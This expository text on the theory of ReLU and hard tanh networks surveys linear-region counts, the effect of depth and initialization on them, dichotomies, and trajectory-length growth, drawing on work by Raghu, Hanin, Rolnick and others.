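Because of the loss of dimensions, narrow layers lower the maximum number of linear regions, especially when they come early in the network. Serra and colleagues call this effect a bottleneck. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, residual connections prevent it, so residual networks tend to have more linear regions.

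The bottleneck can also reverse the advantage of depth. With four inputs, one layer of four neurons can produce all 16 patterns, but two layers of two neurons can produce at most 11. Serra and colleagues proved that when a network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons split into several equal layers. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so this applies to MNIST networks with up to 784 hidden neurons. The exponential advantage of depth applies to networks with few inputs relative to their size, so it can't by itself explain why deep networks do well on images.

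### Counting the regions of a given network

Bounds depend only on the architecture, so comparing two settings of the weights requires an actual count. Along a straight line, x = x₀ + t·v, an exact count is easy:

1. Each first-layer z is a linear function of t, so solving one equation gives the value of t at which the neuron switches.
2. Between two neighboring switches, each second-layer z is also linear in t, so the same calculation finds the second layer's switches.
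3. Repeating this for every layer divides the line into intervals, and by convexity each interval has a different pattern.

In the small network, the switches along the line x₂ = 2 are at x₁ = −1, 0, 2 and 4, so the line passes through five activation regions.

*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) describes how to count regions in a plane through three data points by adding a linear layer in front of the network to turn two coordinates in the plane into a full input. The extended network has two inputs, and its regions are polygons that each further layer cuts along straight lines. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions this way in planes through the origin and two training images.

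A plane crosses only a small share of the regions in the full input space. One layer of 100 neurons makes at most 5,051 regions in a plane, but up to 2^100, or about 10^30, in a space of 784 dimensions. Counting regions in a plane can still be useful for comparing networks if the planes are chosen in the same way.

To count regions over the full input space, Serra and colleagues gave each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Linear constraints tie these variables to the input, and a standard optimization program lists every combination of values that some input produces. They applied the method to MNIST networks with two hidden layers and 22 hidden neurons in total, training ten networks for each way of dividing the neurons between the layers. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, those with more regions tended to have lower training and test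 errors. When one layer was very narrow, the network could have many regions and still perform poorly. Serra and colleagues call these results initial evidence. Because they counted regions after training, the results do not show that a count at initialization would have predicted the errors.

Counting regions exactly is unlikely to become practical for large networks. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so a fast general method would solve a large class of counting problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear region. No fast method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor unless common assumptions about computational complexity are false. These results concern the worst case, and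 particular networks may be easier. Most experiments on networks of realistic size count regions only along lines and planes in the input space.

### Dichotomies

Raghu and colleagues' third measure is the number of dichotomies, the different ways a network can label s fixed inputs as its weights vary. Each input's label is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the network's output, so there are 2^s possible labelings.

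Raghu and colleagues tested hard tanh networks with σ_w² = 8 and no biases on 15 random inputs, which have 32,768 possible labelings. They moved the first layer's weights along the arc W cos t + W′ sin t between two random matrices W and W′, in a million small steps, and left all other layers unchanged. The number of labelings the networks produced grew exponentially with depth but only slowly with width. They also varied the weights of later layers in networks of width 128. The result depended only on the number of layers above the varied one, not on total depth.

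This growth is closely related to the growth in transitions. If an input moves along the arc x cos t + x′ sin t, the first layer computes Wx cos t + Wx′ sin t. If the weights move along a similar arc instead, it computes Wx cos t + W′x sin t. The two expressions behave similarly for random weights and inputs, though they are not equivalent. Each input's label should therefore flip about as often as the output changes sign along a curve of inputs. Raghu and colleagues found that the number of these sign changes is proportional to trajectory length.

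This count covers only a single path through the weights and one set of random inputs, unlike the VC dimension. It therefore measures random networks and is only weakly connected to training. In wide networks, the sequence of labelings resembled a random walk that flips one randomly chosen label at a time. Such a walk passes through many labelings without moving toward the correct one.

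## How many activation patterns random and trained networks use

A ReLU network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons has at most 529³ (about 148 million) activation regions, and hand-picked weights can produce at least 44 million. With random weights, the same network has around 4,600. Ordinary training tends to change this number by only a small factor, though the number can fall much further when training fails.

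### The average for random weights

In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of regions. Write N for the total number of hidden neurons. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one output whose random weights and biases meet four conditions:

1. The weights have a joint probability density, so no particular setting has a positive probability.
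2. The biases have a density too, even when all the weights and the other biases are known.
3. Gradients stay moderate: for every neuron, every input and every k ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^k is at most C_grad^k.
4. Biases spread out: for any k neurons, the density in condition 2 is at most C_bias^k.

For any large enough cube in the input space, the theorem then gives

(average number of regions in the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (T·N)^m / m!

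if N is at least m, where T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. (If N is smaller than m, the limit is 2^N, which allows every pattern.) The depth L does not appear in the formula. It can still matter through C_grad, which in He-initialized networks of constant width depends on L/n, so the theorem is most useful for networks that are wide compared with their depth.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single input. Let s(x) be the weighted sum that a neuron receives before it adds its bias b. The neuron switches only where s(x) = −b, so the number of regions on an interval is at most one plus the number of such crossings, added up over all neurons. Because b is random, we can average over its possible values. If ρ is the density of b, the average number of crossings for one neuron is

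∫ (number of points x with s(x) = −b) · ρ(b) db ≤ C_bias · ∫ |s′(x)| dx.

The inequality holds because adding up the crossings over all levels gives the total distance s travels up and down. If the average slope is at most C_grad, the neuron adds at most C_bias · C_grad boundaries per unit of input length, whichever layer it is in.

A neuron therefore switches many times only if its weighted sum either swings repeatedly over a wide range, which requires steep slopes, or oscillates within a narrow range that contains −b. The sawtooth network has these steep slopes, but random weights of a sensible size make both cases unlikely.

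Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, N. In their untrained MNIST networks, a line through the origin and a training image crossed very close to N regions. If about N boundaries cross each line, we would expect on the order of N^m regions in m dimensions.

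A second argument suggests how many regions there actually are, instead of only an upper limit. With weights of variance 2/n, the gradients of the neurons have the same average size in every layer and no preferred direction. A neuron in the third layer should therefore cut the input space about as often as one in the first. The whole network should then have about as many regions as a single layer of N neurons, which is roughly N^m/m!. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608, about 32,000 times fewer than the upper bound of 148 million. (A single layer of 96 neurons makes exactly 4,657.)

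This estimate is a heuristic, but counts in random networks agree with it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some experiments. The number of regions varies between random deep networks but not between random single-layer ones, so Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects the spread around the average more than the average itself.

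The theorem alone is much weaker than the estimate. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick drew the biases with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the bias density peaks at about 399. T grows with C_bias, so the theorem would allow far more than 4,608 regions in a square of side 1. The evidence that real networks have so few regions comes mainly from counting them.

### Counts during training

The theorem does not require independent weights, so it also covers trained networks as long as their gradients stay moderate and their biases stay spread out. Because neither condition is guaranteed to hold, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while training networks with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

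On MNIST, they counted regions in planes through the input space over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), averaging over ten runs for each architecture and five planes for each run. The number started near N²/2, fell slightly, then recovered, and it never grew exponentially. Their earlier experiments found the same dip and recovery along lines, in networks that reached 95 to 98 percent test accuracy. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout.

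MNIST is an easy task, however, and the networks may not have needed more regions. Hanin and Rolnick therefore tested memorization, which should favor a function that changes often. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons, counting regions along 100 lines in each of 40 runs. The estimate for this network is 96 regions per line. Networks that had to memorize more labels had slightly more regions after training, but never more than a small multiple of the starting number.

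They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions rose from about 4,608, and it rose further when the network had more to memorize, except at the largest amount, where the network essentially failed to learn. No learning rate they tried produced more than a small multiple of 4,608 regions, so the learning rate did not explain the modest growth.

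### Why weight scale barely changes the total

Raghu and colleagues had suggested that larger initial weights should produce more regions. Larger weights make gradients steeper, which raises the theorem's upper limit on the number of regions per unit of volume. But the local density of regions can change without changing the total number.

For any positive c, ReLU(c·t) = c·ReLU(t), so multiplying every bias by c changes the function a network computes from f(x) to c·f(x/c). This scales the network's map of regions by a factor of c, which changes the number of regions in a fixed square but not in the whole plane.

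Now multiply every weight by c and leave the biases alone. The first layer receives

c·W_1 x + b_1 = c·(W_1 x + b_1/c).

Scaling all weights by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases of layer l by c^l, because the factor c passes through ReLU and each layer multiplies by c again. In a network with one hidden layer, this changes all the biases by the same factor, so the total number of regions stays exactly the same. With three layers and c = 2, the second layer's biases shrink by a factor of 2 relative to the first layer's, and the third layer's by a factor of 4. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that such uneven changes approximately preserve the total.

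Their memorization experiments support the conjecture. The number of regions depended little on the initial weight scale, before or during training, even though a poor scale kept accuracy low. Among networks with the same accuracy, those that started with larger weights had more regions.

The argument does not apply to the hard tanh networks that Raghu and colleagues studied, because hard tanh lacks the scaling property. The total number of regions may also have little to do with the data. With two inputs, He initialization gives the first-layer weights a standard deviation of 1, so biases of around 0.001 put most of the first layer's lines within about 0.001 of the origin. Most of the roughly 4,600 initial regions must be tiny and crowded together there, where few training examples are likely to be.

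### Harder tasks with fewer regions

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, avoided this problem by counting only the regions that intersect a square or cube containing the data, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. They also proved a limit for straight lines through an input space of any dimension. If the activation function has K breakpoints, each neuron can cut each existing piece of the line at most K times, so the line passes through at most

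(K·n_1 + 1)(K·n_2 + 1) ⋯ (K·n_L + 1)

pieces, where n_l is the width of layer l. For three ReLU layers of 32 neurons, this is 33³ = 35,937. A network that exactly matches a target with Q pieces along a line therefore needs at least (L/K)·(Q^(1/L) − 1) neurons.

To find out how many neurons training needs in practice, they trained ReLU networks with three layers of equal width on one-input target functions with a known number of pieces. The widths ranged from 2 to 64, with three runs for each. A run succeeded if its error was at most 0.02 at every point on a dense grid.

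| Pieces in the target | Neurons needed in theory (at least) | Smallest network that succeeded in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 neurons |
| 8 | 3 | 150 neurons |
| 12 | 4 | 138 neurons |
| 16 | 5 | 144 neurons |
| 24 | 6 | none up to 192 neurons |
| 32 | 7 | none up to 192 neurons |

The theoretical minimum may be unattainable, but the architecture's capacity is not the main reason for the gap. A single hidden layer needs only about one neuron per piece, so a small network can easily represent a target with four pieces. Smaller networks might have succeeded with a longer training run or a looser error limit.

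Qi and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on random two-dimensional points with random labels. Before training, the network had about 1,150 regions in the square, a quarter of the 4,608 estimated for the whole plane.

| Random points | Regions at the start | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
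| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

They use "expressivity saturation" for this decline, in which the trained network uses fewer regions as the task gets harder, although its architecture allows as many as before. The number of regions does not always fall, since 500 points produced far more than 200. With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. The decline also appeared in other set-ups. With 5,000 points, a different initialization gave 579 regions and plain stochastic gradient descent gave 962, both below the starting number. Adding a residual connection did not prevent the collapse at 10,000 points.

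The difference persists at similar numbers of weight updates, so it isn't explained by an epoch with more points containing more updates. With batches of 32 examples, the network trained on 10,000 points had 41 regions after 100 epochs, or about 31,000 updates. With 200 points, it had 2,139 regions after about 35,000 updates.

A more likely explanation is that the network could not fit the labels. It has fewer than 2,300 weights and biases, far too few to memorize 10,000 random labels. When the network cannot separate nearby points with conflicting labels, it minimizes the loss by giving them all nearly the same output, and a nearly constant function needs few regions. If so, the failure to fit caused the low number of regions, rather than the reverse, though the experiment does not test this directly.

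The number of regions changed less in three dimensions, perhaps because training lasted only 100 epochs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,657 regions in the cube. It had 12,209 after training on 10,000 random points and 6,163 after training on 100,000. A narrower network, with three layers of 16 neurons, started with 868 regions and ended with 1,281 on the smaller dataset and 608 on the larger one.

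On data with a learnable pattern, training increased the number of regions. With three layers of 64 neurons, it rose from 4,112 to 7,082 on two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, and from 4,113 to 8,579 on five classes based on distance from a center. The reported uncertainties for all these experiments may be too small, because the runs probably shared the same initial weights. Their starting numbers differ by only a few regions, whereas independently initialized deep networks should differ more.

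The number of activation patterns never rose as much as fourfold in the random-label experiments, which agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's results. However, it fell by a factor of 28 at 10,000 points, which disagrees with their results and shows that a trained network does not always stay close to its starting number.

### Few regions in successful networks

The number of regions can fall even when training succeeds. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, defined "local complexity" as the average density of region boundaries near the data when a little random noise is added to the biases. Their approximate formula multiplies the size of each neuron's gradient by the density of its noisy bias at the switching point, then sums these products over the neurons that affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem limits both the gradient size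 and the bias density.

Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting with weights at twice the usual scale. Late in training, local complexity dropped, and the network became more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Their networks trained with stronger weight decay typically had lower local complexity. Regions can also stay almost unchanged while a network learns. In the kernel regime, the weights barely move from their starting values, yet the network can still fit its training data.

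The number of regions is also a poor guide to accuracy. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same encoder with different objectives and counted regions in a plane through three images. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0 percent accuracy. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, reached 83.5 percent with 4,297 regions. MoCo, a related method, had twice as many regions as SimCLR but 66.4 percent accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, a network trained to place images of the same class close together had about half as many regions as the classifier but was more accurate (82.0 against 80.1 percent).

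Counting regions gives a boundary the same weight whether the slope changes there by a thousandth or the function reverses direction. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the number of regions can overstate how nonlinear a network effectively is.

### Functions that exist but that training misses

Networks with exponentially many regions exist, but training doesn't find them, possibly because they are fragile. Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network with 2^k teeth and 3k + 4 neurons, and most of the structure disappeared. They show this in a plot of one example and don't count the remaining teeth.

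Some errors of this size do less damage. Suppose each tent in the sawtooth reaches a height of only 0.9, so its slopes are ±1.8 instead of ±2. After ten compositions, the function has a slope of ±1.8^10, or about ±357, almost everywhere, so it rises and falls by a total of about 357 between x = 0 and x = 1. Each piece can cover at most 0.9 of that total movement, so the function must have at least 397 pieces, compared with 1,024 originally. The number of pieces keeps growing exponentially with depth as long as the tent's slopes are steeper than ±1. Random weights at the He scale preserve the average squared length of the signal instead of stretching it, which is another reason they don't produce a sawtooth.

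Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) proved in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* that gradient descent can fail on a task even when the architecture can solve it perfectly. Their task is based on the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After q steps, points in the 2^q remaining intervals belong to the positive class and points in the gaps to the negative class. A deep network can fold the intervals on top of one another and classify the points with a number of neurons proportional to q, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many.

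In the hardest version, all the negative examples come from the gaps that the last step removed. The proof that gradient descent fails on it goes as follows:

1. Before the last step, the remaining intervals have a total length of only (2/3)^(q−1). When q is large, the boundaries of a random network probably miss all of them.
2. The network's output is then a straight line on each of these intervals.
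3. Each interval has negative examples in the middle and positive ones placed symmetrically on both sides. The average output is therefore the same for both classes.
4. Any small change to the weights shifts both averages equally, so it cannot improve the loss. The gradient over the whole distribution is zero, and the error stays at one half.

With a finite sample, the gradient is not exactly zero, but the loss is so flat for almost all weights that random steps are unlikely to reach a good solution.

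The proof needs extreme conditions. It requires about 39 steps for a network of depth 10 and width 100 to fail with 90 percent probability. The intervals are then around 10⁻¹⁹ wide, too narrow for standard double precision to resolve near 1. The proof also assumes much smaller initial weights than He initialization gives, with a variance 2,400 times smaller at width 100.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five steps, using a million updates. When the negative examples came evenly from all five levels, deeper networks did better than shallow ones, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. When most negative examples came from the finest level, accuracy fell sharply. The same happened with two other fractals, but not with the Sierpinski triangle when the network was wide.

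They conjecture that, in general, gradient descent will fail to train deep networks on tasks where shallow networks can barely do better than guessing. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, proves under technical assumptions that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a class of functions only if three-layer networks of bounded width can approximate those functions at least weakly, though this condition is not sufficient. The functions for which depth has the largest theoretical advantage are therefore among those that deep networks are least likely to learn.

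### Networks built to keep many regions

Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, argue that the limit comes from how networks are usually initialized and trained. Gradient descent cannot directly increase the number of regions, because a small enough change to the weights usually leaves that number the same, so its gradient is zero. In one of their randomly initialized networks, the first two layers created no boundaries within the range of the data, and no tiny adjustment would have created one.

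The solution is to make each layer compute a tent function, whose peak can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and to train the peak positions instead of the weights. The peak positions determine the weights. L layers produce 2^L linear pieces wherever the peaks lie, so this training cannot reduce the number of pieces. One extra neuron per layer adds up the tents with shrinking coefficients, as in the series for x², and another supplies the biases. A formula sets the coefficients from the peak positions so that the sum approaches a smooth curve as depth increases. After this "pretraining", ordinary training adjusts the weights without the constraint.

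They tested networks with five hidden layers of four neurons each on smooth functions of one input, using 500 points and 30 runs per method. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the functions.

| Method | x³, best run | x³, average | x¹¹, best run | x¹¹, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random weights | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻² |
| Many regions at the start only | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
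| Many regions kept during pretraining | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The averages exaggerate the benefit, because about half of the standard networks had a layer in which every neuron was off, so no gradient could pass through. Networks with only four neurons per layer are especially prone to this. The best runs are a fairer comparison, and in them the new method is still better by a factor of about 270 for x³ and 25 for x¹¹. For x¹¹, starting with many regions made little difference to the best run unless pretraining also preserved them. The networks with many regions also did better on new points after training on only ten points.

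These test functions favor the construction, however, because they all curve in only one direction, as it requires. Milkert and colleagues can combine several such networks to handle other functions, but the results on images were less impressive. They replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained these layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The modified network was ahead of the standard one early in training, but their final accuracies were similar. Milkert and colleagues suggest that classification may not need such precise boundaries.

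Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, used a gentler method that leaves the parameters as they are. Within a region, the distance from an input x to a neuron's boundary is |z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖, where z is the neuron's pre-activation. They penalized the size of z early in training to draw boundaries toward the data. This increased the number of regions and improved results on small artificial datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy was again better early in training and about the same at the end.

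The extra regions may not have caused the faster start. If the penalty shrinks a neuron's incoming weights and bias by the same factor, z and its gradient shrink together and the boundary does not move. The penalty also changes the scale of the signal, which can itself affect training speed.

### Region counts, depth and trainability

At initialization, the total number of regions depends mainly on the number of neurons and inputs, while whether a deep network trains depends heavily on its depth, weight scale and learning rate. Lowering σ_w² from 2 to 1 makes the signal vanish in a deep ReLU network, but if Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture is right, it leaves the total number of regions about the same. The learning rate cannot affect the initial number. So the total is unlikely to predict which of two networks of similar size will train. Some methods for choosing architectures still use region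 counts as one score among several.

A count taken during training is more informative but still ambiguous. A collapse to a few dozen regions on a difficult task is a sign that the network has stopped fitting the data, but one can see this from the training loss with much less computation. A moderate decline can occur either when training fails or when a successful network becomes simpler. The number of regions near the data may be more useful than the total, because it does change with the scale of the weights and biases, but none of these experiments tested whether its initial value predicts training success across depths and weight scales.

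Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth helps optimization more than expressivity, but the evidence supports only part of this. Depth adds few regions in practice, at least in small fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick also cite Ba and Caruana, who found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate trained deep ones. In those cases, the shallow architecture could express a similar function, but the function was hard to learn from the original data.

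The claim about optimization is more speculative. Hanin and Rolnick reach it mostly by elimination, but two networks with the same number of regions can still compute very different functions. In the Cantor experiments with examples from all levels, deeper networks reached higher accuracy and used their parameters more efficiently. This could be because they expressed the fine detail better, because they were easier to optimize, or both. Added depth also often makes plain fully connected networks harder to optimize. If depth does help optimization, the number of regions is not the reason, since deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons have about the same number of regions on average.

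## Trajectory length and how it changes with depth

Raghu and colleagues measure trajectory length by moving the input along a curve and recording the length of the curve that each layer produces. This length depends strongly on the scale of the weights, unlike a region count. Raghu and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially with depth, but their result for ReLU networks contained an error, and at He initialization the average length does not grow.

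### Measuring the length of a curve

A trajectory is a curve x(t) in the input space, with t running from 0 to 1. It can be a straight line between two inputs x₀ and x₁, or an arc:

x(t) = cos(πt/2)·x₀ + sin(πt/2)·x₁.

The arc is a quarter circle if x₀ and x₁ are perpendicular and equally long. The length of a trajectory is the usual arc length,

l(x) = ∫ ‖dx/dt‖ dt,

which adds up the distances between neighboring points. As the input moves along x(t), the activations of layer l trace out their own curve, h_l(x(t)), whose length we can measure in the same way. The length distortion is the length of the output curve divided by that of the input curve.

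We estimate trajectory length by sampling points along the input curve, passing each through the network, and adding up the distances between neighboring points at every layer. The table shows this calculation for the small network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, using four points on a quarter circle of radius 2.

| Angle | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
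| 0° | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | (0.73, 1.73) | (0.73, 1) | 1.20 |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | (0, 1.73) | (0, 1.73) | −1.73 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Length from four points | 3.11 | 2.93 | 5.18 | 14.46 |
| Exact length | 3.14 | 3.05 | 5.63 | 14.66 |

The length distortion is 14.66/3.14, or about 4.7. Using only four points slightly underestimates the lengths because the straight segments between them are shorter than the curves they replace, so experiments use many more points.

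If the input is a straight line and the network is piecewise linear, one can compute the trajectory's length without sampling error. The network stretches the line by a constant factor within each activation region, so one can find the region boundaries, multiply the length of each interval between them by its factor, and add the results to get the total length.

### Following a small difference through the layers

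The proof by Raghu and colleagues follows two neighboring points on the trajectory. Let δ_l be the difference between their activations at layer l. If a layer multiplies the average size of this difference by at least some factor, then it also multiplies the average length of the whole curve by at least that factor. The steps are:

1. The biases cancel when we subtract one point from the other. The new difference is therefore W_{l+1}δ_l, with zeros for the neurons that are on a flat piece of their activation function. For ReLU, these are the neurons that are off. For hard tanh, they are the saturated neurons, whose output is stuck at −1 or 1.
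2. The same weights determine both which neurons are on a flat piece and how much the others stretch the difference. To separate the two effects, split δ_l into a part parallel to the current activation h_l and a part perpendicular to it. For normally distributed weights, W_{l+1} acts on the two directions independently. Knowing which neurons are on a flat piece therefore reveals nothing about what happens to the perpendicular part.
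3. If a of the n neurons are not on a flat piece, the perpendicular part becomes a list of a independent normal numbers, and its typical size changes by a factor of σ_w·√(a/n). The parallel part only shifts these numbers by fixed amounts, which cannot reduce their average length.
4. Keep the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to the new activation h_{l+1}, which loses at most one dimension, and repeat. The factors of all the layers multiply.

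The proof does not cover a trajectory that runs straight out from the origin, because the difference between neighboring points has no component perpendicular to their position vectors. For a random circular arc, almost all of this difference is perpendicular.

Because of the third step, the growth depends on the activation function. About half of the neurons in a random ReLU layer are on, so the growth factor should be about σ_w/√2. In a hard tanh network with large weights, the share of unsaturated neurons is proportional to 1/σ_w, so the factor should be proportional to σ_w·√(1/σ_w) = √σ_w. Larger weights stretch the differences more but also saturate more neurons, which cancels part of the gain.

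The published theorem gives these lower bounds on the average length after L layers, as multiples of the input length:

- ReLU: O(σ_w·√n / √(n + 1))^L
- Hard tanh: O(σ_w·√n / √(σ_w² + σ_b² + n·√(σ_w² + σ_b²)))^L

In both, depth is in the exponent and width affects only the base. For a wide hard tanh network without biases, the base is proportional to √σ_w. The constant hidden by the O matters because it is also raised to the power L. In the proof, it is about 0.45 for wide hard tanh networks, so the bound guarantees growth only when σ_w is above about 5. Since hard tanh never increases a distance, the average growth per layer is at most about σ_w, which rules out exponential growth when σ_w is below 1. These two bounds don't determine whether the length grows exponentially when σ_w is between 1 and about 5. The chaotic phase, which a later section covers, gives a more precise threshold.

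### Why transitions follow length

Raghu and colleagues also proved a link between trajectory length and the number of transitions for hard tanh networks. They assumed that every neuron is saturated except when it is switching from one end of its range to the other, and that these switches are very fast. A switch between −1 and 1 moves the layer's activation a distance of 2 along one axis and involves two transitions, one into the linear middle piece and one out of it. If neurons switch one at a time, the length of the layer's curve therefore equals its number of transitions.

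The number of transitions grows because each switch can cause others in the next layer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer gives one of its inputs a weight that is larger in size than the sum of all its other terms. When that input changes sign, the neuron switches too. With no biases, the probability of this is about

1 − (2/π)·arctan(√n) ≈ 2/(π√n).

At width 100, each neuron responds in this way to about 6.3 percent of the neurons in the layer below, or about six neurons. The number of transitions therefore grows by a factor of at least about six from one layer to the next. In general, this factor is proportional to √n, where n is the width. With biases, it is proportional to √n/√(1 + σ_b²/σ_w²).

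The saturation assumption is hard to satisfy. The hard tanh length bound approaches the same √n growth only if σ_w is much larger than the width. At width 100 and σ_w² = 64, about a tenth of the neurons are unsaturated at any moment. However, Raghu and colleagues found that transitions were proportional to length across networks of various depths, widths and weight variances, including settings where the assumption does not hold.

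The link is weaker for ReLU because its output has no fixed range. Doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer doubles the length of that layer's curve, but the layer's neurons still switch at the same inputs.

### The missing factor of two

For ReLU, the last step of Raghu and colleagues' proof gives a growth factor of σ_w·√n/(2·√(n + 1)), but the published theorem omits the 2. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) pointed out the omission in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* and confirmed it with Raghu and colleagues.

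Without the 2, the bound seems to guarantee that trajectory length in a wide network at He initialization (σ_w² = 2) grows by a factor of 1.41 per layer, or about 1,000 over twenty layers. The corrected bound guarantees only that each layer keeps at least 71 percent of the length, so the length could shrink a thousandfold over twenty layers. It therefore provides no evidence of growth at this standard initialization. The O in the published formula could absorb the missing constant, but then the formula could not show whether the length grows or shrinks at any particular weight scale.

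There was a hint of this in the original experiments, where Raghu and colleagues were surprised to find that trajectory length did not grow exponentially in a convolutional network with σ_w² = 2 before training.

### Expected length at He initialization

Hanin and colleagues calculated the average instead of only a lower bound. For a ReLU network with m inputs, q outputs and hidden layers of widths n_1, …, n_L, they found

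average length distortion ≈ C · √(q/m) · exp(−(5/8)·(1/n_1 + … + 1/n_L)).

(They count the output layer, so their depth is L + 1.) The constant C depends only on the number of outputs and is about 0.80 for one output, 0.95 for five and 0.98 for ten. The result holds for any smooth input curve, and the error in the exponent is on the order of the sum of 1/n_l².

The derivation relies on each layer stretching the curve independently. A short piece of the curve with direction u is stretched by the factor ‖Ju‖, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives at that point. J is a product of one matrix per layer. The direction that comes out of one layer is independent of the next layer's weights, and with random weights each neuron is on or off as if by a fair coin toss. So for any point and direction, ‖Ju‖ has the same distribution as a product of independent random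 factors, one per layer.

For a hidden layer of width n, the squared factor is

X = (2/n) · (sum of N squared standard normal numbers),

where N is the number of neurons that are on. On average N is n/2, so the average of X is exactly 1. This is the same balance between ReLU and the weight variance that led to He initialization.

Length depends on √X, and the average of a square root is less than the square root of the average. If X has average 1 and a small variance, the average of √X is about 1 − Var(X)/8. Var(X) is 5/n, of which 4/n comes from the random weights and 1/n from the random number of active neurons. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the average length by about 1 − 5/(8n), and the product of these factors over all layers gives the exponential in the formula.

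For example, take twenty hidden layers of width 20, five inputs and five outputs. The sum of 1/width is 1 and √(q/m) is also 1, so the average length distortion is

0.9515 · e^(−5/8) ≈ 0.51.

At width 200, it would be about 0.89. Depth shortens the curve, but only slightly when the network is much wider than it is deep.

The formula is correct if the output weights have variance 1/n, which the numbers here assume. Hanin and colleagues state it for variance 2/n in every layer, but the output layer has no ReLU to halve the mean square. By the same calculation, using 2/n there makes every length √2 times larger, or 0.72 instead of 0.51 in the example. This factor is the same at any depth, so it doesn't change the conclusion about growth.

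### How much the length varies

Hanin and colleagues prove a limit on how much the length distortion varies between random networks. The average squared distortion is at most q/m, so the variance is also at most q/m. In the example, the standard deviation is therefore at most 1, which is still large compared with the average of 0.51. For a very short input curve, it is about 0.86. Higher moments are bounded by expressions that grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width, so very large distortions are rare in networks that are wide compared with their depth.

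In narrow networks, the typical length is smaller than the average. In the same example, a typical short piece of the curve shrinks to roughly a quarter of its length, but a few random draws stretch it and raise the average to one half. Kogler and colleagues found the same pattern in the signal length of leaky ReLU networks and proved that the random variation in the logarithm of this length grows like the square root of depth. They propose choosing the weight scale so that the logarithm has no systematic trend, then drawing several random initializations and keeping one that produces an output of about the right length.

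The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. In a wide network at He initialization, a single ReLU layer stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 2.4. If these directions lined up in all twenty layers, the total stretch would be about 45 million, but with random weights they have no tendency to line up. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) studies the largest possible stretch, known as the Lipschitz constant, for random ReLU networks.

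Hanin and colleagues tested their formula by passing a straight line through randomly initialized networks with five inputs and five outputs, using 500 initializations for each architecture. The average lengths closely matched the predictions and decreased with depth, faster in narrow networks. The lower bounds from earlier work were far below the measured values. In a separate test, the average length decreased in the same way as the sum of 1/width increased, whether networks had constant width, alternating widths or a change of width halfway through. The standard deviation did not generally increase with depth.

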